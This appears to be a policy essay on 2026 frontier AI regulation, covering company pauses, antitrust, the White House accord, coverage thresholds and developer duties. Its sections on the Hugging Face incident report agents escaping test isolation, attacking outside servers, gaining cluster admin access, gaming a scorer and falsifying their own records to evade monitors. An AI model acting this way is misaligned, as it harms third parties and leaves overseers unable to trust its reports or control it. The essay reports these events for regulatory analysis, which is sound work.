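In summer and autumn 2026, developers sometimes put other concerns ahead of speed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

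A longer interruption followed in September, after an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models and stop running them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

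These decisions took OpenAI time and money. Its new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, that its new requirements slow releases, but it still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back.

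Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In November, it also announced a six-week delay to its next model.

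No law required these pauses, as far as either company has said, and neither waited for its rivals to agree. Much of the reason for pausing was technical. Each company's models had just done something their developers didn't intend, and training them further without a fix risked a repeat.

But the companies had other reasons to stop. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes state attorneys general, federal regulators, congressional committees and private plaintiffs pursuing AI companies more aggressively by October. A developer that had carried on unchanged and then caused a second breach would have been in a far worse position in court and in the press. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

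The developer of GPT-6.1 Astra also had a commercial reason to shelve the release. Businesses don't want an AI agent with access to their systems to exceed its instructions, so a model that does this is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. The decision is therefore better evidence of how developers handle harms to their customers than of how they handle harms to other people.

OpenAI did not pause every release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on November 5 the company gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", the top level in its framework. Limiting access let the company sell a very capable product while keeping it from the public. The pauses show that a developer can put safety ahead of a release date without a common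 rule, at least after a serious scare, but the developer also decides when the scare is over.

### The race to the top

Amodei and others at Anthropic have long argued that competition can also make developers more careful. When a leading company adopts a safety practice and publicises it, customers, employees and regulators come to expect it, so rivals copy it to avoid looking careless. The first company then has to do something better to stand out. Amodei calls this a race to the top. It also gives a safety-minded company a reason to stay near the frontier, since few rivals will feel pressure to copy a company that has fallen behind.

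Some of the record fits this theory. Anthropic published a framework in 2023, and 15 other companies joined it in promising one at the Seoul summit. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly pledged to do the same. Public pressure could also explain both cases, since governments had organised the summit and the second pledge came weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

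The theory works best for measures that are visible and fairly cheap. Developers are least likely to copy costly measures, such as a month of extra testing. Anthropic, for example, promises in its policy to try to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, and even then it doesn't promise to delay a model.

Weaker promises can also spread between developers. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to respond to a careless rival, and ten months later Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge. OpenAI's change may not have influenced Anthropic's, but Anthropic's would have been harder to defend if every rival had kept a firm pledge.

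Outsiders also can't easily reward the best safety practices if they can't tell which ones are best. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. If customers can't distinguish a strict promise from a vague one, a rival can use similar wording without doing the same safety work. Audits against a common standard would help customers tell the difference, so supporters of the theory have a reason to want uniform rules.

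### Asking to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The letter didn't commit the signatories or their employers to do anything. It is useful as evidence of the pressure because the signatories see it first-hand, though they were also arguing for a policy.

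Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that AI agents outside human control might be only six months away from taking over the internet, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The other two depend on other developers and countries, and the essay did not commit any of them to take part.

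OpenAI made a related appeal to governments that month, calling for international standards partly to solve collective action problems among countries (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*).

#### Why rivals can't simply agree

Antitrust law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. If developer A decides by itself to spend March on biological tests, that is legal. If developer B notices and independently decides to do the same, that is normally legal too. But if A and B agree that neither will ship before April 1, they may have broken the law, because their customers have lost a month in which the companies would have competed.

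A good motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that price pressure would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court held that companies and professions can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that they should take that argument to Congress. Rivals have more room to agree on technical standards, because courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against its effect on competition.

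On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. As evidence, they cite the July letter, Amodei's essay and the public support that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the essay the same day. According to CBS News, they argue that antitrust law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

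The court has to decide whether a set of public statements amounts to an agreement. The plaintiffs don't object to any company slowing down by itself. They say that a competitive market allows for responsibility, a view close to the race-to-the-top theory. They also say that the companies want to replace "individual accountability" with collective restraint.

Amodei anticipated the problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver would remove the legal risk of talking, but each developer could still leave the arrangement at any time. A law that required A and B to run the same month of tests would avoid both problems, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other.

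By late October, Crowell & Moring was referring to more than one antitrust suit. Amodei's November 30 proposals include a waiting period for new models, which would put part of the delay into law. His company had already been asking for legislation in June, so the proposals don't show that the lawsuits changed his mind.

#### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. The accord did not address the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

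The accord is one page long. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the team and the auditor.

The accord is more specific than many earlier pledges and covers the research stage as well as release, but it is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies can therefore both comply while doing very different amounts of testing. On legislation, the accord states only that it may make sense to turn the steps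 into law "over time".

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Standards are hard to separate from the pace of releases, because if the six companies agree on a minimum set of tests that takes two months to run, they have also agreed to wait at least that long before releasing a model.

Public pressure probably explains the accord better than competition or technical judgement does. It came after a summer of breaches and amid growing calls for regulation, and several signatories were already taking some of the steps in it. Signing also let companies that wanted to avoid binding rules show, with little effort, that they had acted. That motive is less likely for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both asked Congress for legislation.

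After officials met the six companies on December 3, the White House announced a timetable for the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Missing these dates may embarrass a company in front of the president, but the accord gives him no way to penalise the company.

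## Which developers and models the rules cover

The White House accord applies to the six companies that signed it. A law also has to reach companies that would refuse to sign and companies that don't exist yet, so legislators need to define who is covered. They can base the definition on training compute, revenue, spending, what a model can do in tests, or a regulator's decision to name a particular model.

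Training compute is the usual starting point because a developer can work it out in advance. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. Compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Revenue and spending are worse guides, but they show which companies can afford to comply.

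Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they give results only after training, and a developer that tests half-heartedly may find nothing and conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. Designation lets a regulator cover a model that falls outside every formula. It also makes the law harder to predict, and a regulator that can choose its targets can single out a company it dislikes.

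### The thresholds

California's SB 53 defines two levels of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) set the same thresholds, but it predates the signed act. The governor signed the act on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

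The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds a third tier. Under the bill text on Representative Lori Trahan's website, a developer and its affiliates add up their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, a company in a higher tier must also do everything the lower tiers require.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act has no revenue test. CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models than any current US state law. Anthropic also proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations, but combines it with a test of the company's size.

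| Law or proposal | Training compute | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, or designation | No test |
| SB 53 and SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Large: more than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Large: more than $50 million revenue **and** at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months |
| | | Very large: more than $5 billion revenue **and** at least $10 billion AI spending over 36 months |
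| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million yearly AI revenue **or** more than $1 billion yearly AI research and development |

The FRONTIER Act's large tier requires $50 million in revenue over 36 months, which averages about $17 million a year. That is far less than California requires, but the Act adds a spending test that California doesn't have. The revenue tests in the three American texts count all of a company's sales, while Anthropic's counts only revenue from AI. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would therefore have to include its grocery sales under the American texts but not under Anthropic's test.

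### Three developers

Suppose three invented developers all sell their models in the United States and the EU.

- The giant trained its latest model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It earned $20 billion last year, mostly from AI, and has spent $35 billion on AI over 36 months.
- The start-up trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $3 billion on AI over 36 months, $2 billion of it on research and development last year, but has earned only $30 million in that time.
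- The lab has 12 employees and earns $2 million a year. It downloaded an open-weight model that another company had trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose) with another 10^23.

| | Giant | Start-up | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Covered | Not covered for systemic risk |
| SB 53 | Large tier | Lower tier | Not covered |
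| SB 315 | Large tier | Lower tier | Probably not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Very large tier | Lowest tier | Probably not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The start-up is the problem case because its low sales leave it with the lightest duties under three of the five texts, even though its model took 20 times the compute of the EU threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. If its model is as dangerous as the giant's, it gains the kind of head start that B had. Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act's large tier would close this gap there, because the start-up already spends three times the required amount.

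The gap may close once the start-up has customers. The FRONTIER Act recalculates a developer's tier on the first day of every month, so the start-up would move up soon after its 36-month revenue passed $50 million. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumped from $20 million to $2 billion in one year would stay in the lower tier until January. But a company that used its best model only internally, to build a better one, might earn almost nothing for years. All three American texts cover such a company from the start of training, even if it never releases a model, but they would keep it in the lowest tier.

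Whether the rules cover the lab depends on how lawyers read the definitions. SB 53 applies only to a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the lab used a thousandth of that. The Illinois and federal definitions are less explicit about whose compute counts. Because they include the original training run in defining a frontier model, a regulator could argue that the lab has "trained" one, but the more natural reading is that the developer must have used the threshold amount itself. In the EU, the Commission's 2025 guidelines generally make a modifier responsible for the new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for this lab would be 10^26 operations.

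Fine-tuning can still bring a larger developer under the American texts, because they count the computation used for fine-tuning toward a model's total. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold. Without this rule, the company could avoid the law by dividing one large training run into two smaller ones.

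### Why the thresholds go out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous ability halves every year. If it is 2 × 10^26 operations today, it would be 10^26 next year, no longer above the American threshold, and would drop below the EU's 10^25 in the fifth year. The model would be just as dangerous, but unless a regulator designated it, its developer would have no duties. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and suggests that governments may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. California's legislature likewise wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

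Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that its training compute barely reflects. They can train a small model on a large model's answers (distillation), or let a finished model reason for longer before it responds. The American definitions count the original training run and later changes to the model, but don't mention the compute that went into a separate model whose answers served as training data.

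Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million, which few organisations can afford. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same run would cost $14 million, and the law would start to cover universities and small companies whose models were well behind the frontier.

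Legislators therefore can't know today whether the threshold will need to go up or down, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department only raise it. Officials would have to review the number at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms, which are mainly a reason to lower it. If they found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, they would have to ask Congress to change the law. The same restriction applies to the revenue and spending thresholds.

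Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definitions of which developers and models the law covers. The legislature then decides. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. A threshold based on training compute makes coverage easy for developers to predict but hard for outsiders to verify, since companies often keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year.

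Spending thresholds also become outdated. A company that learned to train frontier models for $200 million each could stay below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold for years, however much it earned, and face lighter duties because its training was cheaper.

A capability threshold would avoid many of these problems, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law requires testing. Legislators could solve this by requiring developers to test any model above a low compute threshold, then using the results to decide which developers have heavier duties. A start-up and a large company would then face the same rules if their models proved equally dangerous.

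### Open weights and modified models

None of the definitions in SB 53, SB 315 or the FRONTIER Act exempts open-weight models, so a developer that publishes its model's weights has the same duties as one that keeps them private. The FRONTIER Act lists publishing weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification", so a developer that first sold access to a model and later published its weights might have to assess and report on it again.

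Once a model's weights are public, another lab can fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The original developer can't prevent this, and the frontier laws don't cover the lab because it uses too little compute. Lowering the compute threshold to cover the lab would also cover thousands of harmless projects, such as a model fine-tuned on a company's own manuals. A more practical rule would require the original developer to test, before publishing the weights, what the model could do with its safeguards removed. That developer has the money for such tests and decides whether to publish the weights. A country may have trouble enforcing this rule if the developer is abroad.

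According to CSIS, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers.

### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Some proposals instead regulate the companies that build products on other companies' models. These companies know their customers and can test for the problems that matter in a hospital or a bank. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on these companies alone can make the final product less safe. The paper has since appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Laufer's article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* in Fast Company Middle East.

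The article gives the example of a company that turns a general-purpose model into software for summarising doctors' notes. In the simplest version of the theory, the model's developer moves first and brings the product to a safety level of x, at a cost of x². The software company then raises the level to y, at a cost of (y − x)². Safer products sell better, so revenue equals y. If the two companies split it equally, they earn

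developer: y/2 − x²

software company: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without any rule, the software company adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer faces the same trade-off and also contributes 0.25. The product therefore reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator bars the software company from selling any product with a safety level below 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the software company has to provide whatever the developer doesn't. Starting from zero, the software company spends 0.2401 to reach 0.49 and receives 0.245 in revenue, just enough to stay in business. The developer's earnings rise from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

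The effect can be larger than this. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 causes the developer to stop investing, and the product ends up exactly at the minimum. The rule can therefore reduce the product's safety by up to a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 can't reduce safety, since it is higher than the level the companies would choose without the rule.

The formulas give these results for different rules:

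| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer earns | Software company earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the software company | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the software company | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the software company | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the product is twice as safe as it would be without a rule, and both companies earn more. A private promise wouldn't reliably produce this result, because if the developer raised its contribution to 0.5, the software company would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device here, because each company can invest knowing that the other must do its part. The first game between A and B works the same way, except that it involves two rivals instead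 of a supplier and its customer.

A strong rule on the software company alone also produces a safety level of 1, but it takes all of that company's profit. In this simple version, the product becomes less safe because the rule is weak, and the choice of target mostly determines who pays. Laufer and colleagues also studied a version in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In the revised paper, they simulated 105,651 combinations of minimum levels and found that weak rules can backfire even when they apply to both companies, but not when they apply only to the developer.

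The theory fits some risks better than others. It assumes that customers pay for safety, which is plausible for software that might leak patients' records. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons. If the companies would do almost nothing about that danger without a rule, a weak rule could not reduce safety much. The theory also assumes that the software company can make up for whatever safety work the developer leaves out and can only make the product safer, but the lab that removes a model's refusals makes it less safe. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, especially when the weights are open.

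SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their duties on the developer, so they avoid the combination that backfires, which is rules for other companies without comparable duties on developers. Congress could create that combination by accident if it cancelled state duties on developers without comparable replacements and left the rules for other companies in place. The FRONTIER Act would preempt the main state duties on frontier developers and preserve state regulation of companies that use AI, but it would also impose federal duties on developers.

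### Do common rules protect the biggest companies?

The main objection to common rules is that large companies can bear them more easily than their challengers. In September 2026, the opinion newsletter amuse on X argued that a compliance department is a fixed cost, and that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb the expense and the delay while a lab of 12 engineers with a better training run can't. The newsletter also cited Vice President Vance's unease that frontier companies are the ones asking for regulation.

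Their request is weak evidence either way, because a developer caught in the first game would want a law requiring every rival to run the tests, and so would one hoping to keep new rivals out. It is more useful to look at what the rules would cost and whom they would cover.

Reliable cost figures are scarce, so suppose the FRONTIER Act's large tier costs a company $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of the giant's revenue but two thirds of what the start-up has earned in three years. It would add only 1 percent to the $2 billion the start-up spent on research and development last year, so the objection looks strong only when the cost is measured against revenue. A company that can raise billions for chips can probably raise $20 million for compliance, although the work may also take up the time of engineers it can't easily replace.

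Supporters can reply that the tiers already protect small companies. The 12-person lab in the example pays nothing, because its fine-tuning is far below the compute threshold. Even a small team that trained its own model from scratch would have to spend something like $140 million on a single training run before the law applied. The newsletter accepts that the bill wouldn't put a garage lab before a federal licensing board on its first day. The supporters' reply weakens as computing gets cheaper, which is a good reason to let officials raise the threshold but not a reason to stop them from lowering it.

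Under tiered rules, the lighter a start-up's duties are, the less a large developer can rely on it to take the same care. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the same safety standard for equally dangerous models and helping new companies pay to prove that they meet it. Anthropic suggests that a common industry fund could pay evaluators, to keep them independent of the companies they assess. If each company contributed in proportion to its revenue, the fund would also make assessments cheaper for new companies.

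A developer that can afford an audit still needs someone to hire, and Anthropic says a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had the same concern about an earlier draft of SB 53, which delayed audits until 2030 so that the industry could grow. The final law made audits optional. Illinois's engrossed text requires yearly audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would give companies until a year after enactment or 90 days after they first enter the large tier, whichever is later.

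Suppose only three organisations can assess the largest developers, and each has room for two clients. Five established companies would take five of the six places, leaving one for the next two challengers. The newsletter warns of this kind of queue and calls on Congress to require published waiting times and decide whether companies may take valid evidence from one assessor to another. It describes the bill's yearly government study of the assessor market as "useful and late", because the study could find a shortage only after the duty had taken effect.

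Tiering deals with much of this problem. Only very large developers would need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and a company with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending is not a fragile newcomer. The bill's summary also describes these assessments as ongoing, so a developer might not have to delay a release while waiting for a report.

The large tier is more exposed to a shortage of auditors. Its compliance auditors don't need a federal licence, but they need experience with frontier safety, so developers in this tier would compete for the same few specialists. A start-up entering the tier would have 90 days to hire an auditor, though the audit itself could finish later. If every qualified firm were already working for its rivals, the start-up could break the law even if it had done nothing unsafe.

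## What developers must do at each stage

Suppose developer A is large enough to have the heavier duties under California's SB 53. It starts training a model in February 2027, starts using it internally in June, releases it in September and retires it two years later. Over that period, A must produce several documents, some of which are never made public.

### Training and internal use

A needs a safety framework before it releases anything. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, A must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards A then applies, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. Two topics directly concern the research stage. A must describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company,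 and how it manages the risk that such a model gets around human oversight.

The framework must also describe how A protects unreleased weights. A thief who copied the weights in May would get the model without any of the safeguards A planned to add by September. Anthropic proposes to go further and require a security programme that covers the whole development environment and guards against employees as well as outsiders. A would have to hire people to try to break in, then tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether A had fixed them.

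When employees start using the model in June, A must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A sends this summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, and the office keeps it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

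The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that if risk assessments trigger reporting and the law sets no minimum for them, a company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. A can't skip them altogether if its framework promises them, although A writes that framework itself.

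SB 53 also doesn't require A to report how much of its research AI now does. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evaded control. A model that writes most of its successor's code doesn't meet this definition unless one of those dangers follows. Anthropic's proposal treats automated research as a separate risk where it could make biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks worse, and would require developers to test for it and publish a summary of the results.

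Leaving internal use out of the law affects competition. Suppose developers A and B each have a new model that lets researchers do six weeks' work in four, and the law requires three months of testing before release. A keeps its model out of research during the tests, while B uses its model in research. B does four and a half months' work while A does three. Both release on the same day, but B is six weeks ahead on the next model. If the law required six months of testing, B would be three months ahead. A longer testing requirement therefore increases the advantage of using an untested model internally, unless the law covers internal use too.

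### The Hugging Face incident

Rules that take effect at release do not cover models that are never released. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well this and other models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

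The tests used many agents, each working on its own task and supposedly cut off from the internet and the other agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

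The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. Other agents later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the episode did not affect its customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
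| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes the tests |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to the breach |
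| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, but the estimate still suggests that a simple duty to monitor internal tests could have helped.

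#### Why OpenAI may not have had to report it

Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the attack. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, although only California's law was in force in July. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

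In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition would be the hardest to meet. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR partly answered this question in its August report. Agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a false record also misleads any employee who reads it. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes it easier to argue that catastrophic risk had increased.

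The attack may therefore have been reportable, but a regulator would have needed the facts to determine that. This is Arnold and Llerena's main criticism, since incident reports are supposed to supply those facts. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, there was no federal duty to report on internal models or incidents.

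OpenAI went public a day after making the connection, sooner than any of the three state laws would require. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so staying silent would have been risky. A report on the warning signs would have been more useful. If the law had given OpenAI 15 days from late May to report that agents had escaped their isolation, the state would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. Officials might also have missed its significance, since the people at OpenAI who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board. But someone at the company would have had to write the problem down and send it to a person responsible for it.

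The FRONTIER Act's definition is more likely to cover such an episode because, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. Anthropic's June proposal counts it only if someone dies or is injured, so it leaves much of the same gap as the state laws.

In August, during the final days of California's legislative session, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. Such conduct would include the attack, but perhaps not the signs in May, when the agents had defeated only OpenAI's own controls.

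### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea from deploying an AI system to developing it, including training and fine-tuning.

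A test report lists results and often leaves the reader to decide what they prove. A safety case starts with a claim, sets out what has to be true for the claim to hold, and gives evidence for each part. For A's training run, the claim might be that agents in training won't harm anyone outside the company. It could depend on three points:

- The agents can't reach the internet.
- If they do reach it, monitoring software will notice.
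- Staff will then stop them in time.

In OpenAI's July tests, the agents could reach the internet, the monitoring software wasn't running, and the warnings from May hadn't reached the people who needed them. A reviewer can challenge each of these points separately.

Suppose A estimates a 10 percent chance that the isolation fails. Suppose also that its monitors miss 20 percent of failures, and that staff respond too late to 10 percent of those the monitors catch. The chance of harm is then 10 percent × (20 percent + 80 percent × 10 percent), or 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent without the monitors. But agents that can escape may also be able to falsify the records the monitors use, as some did in July. If this caused the monitors to miss 60 percent of failures, the chance of harm would rise to 6.4 percent. A good reviewer would ask whether A had treated the safeguards as independent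 when the same agents could defeat more than one of them.

A safety case can also be wrong. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. A safety case written in April might well have persuaded a careful reviewer. But its first point was plainly false by late May, when a team saw agents on the internet. If OpenAI had needed a valid safety case to keep training, it would then have had to stop training or repair the argument.

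A developer that pauses training while renting 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each pays about $17 million a week for idle chips, and its rivals keep training. If only one developer must make a safety case, it loses ground whenever it finds a problem, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. Requiring a safety case from every developer would remove that disadvantage and cover the research race, which release rules miss, provided that someone other than the developer could reject a weak argument.

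OpenAI has since adopted some narrower rules that would be easier to check. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An inspector could confirm from the logs whether staff complied. Such rules are less adaptable than a safety case, but judging compliance with them doesn't depend on how well the company argues.

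### Release

SB 53 requires A to publish a transparency report by the day it releases its model in September. A system card is enough if it contains the required information. As a large developer, A must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A frontier developer in the lower revenue tier can leave these summaries out and list basics such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to include risk assessments, so a start-up with a dangerous model could no longer omit them.

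SB 53 doesn't specify which tests developers must run. Anthropic proposes requiring them to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. A developer couldn't skip one of these to avoid awkward results, but it would still choose how to test for it.

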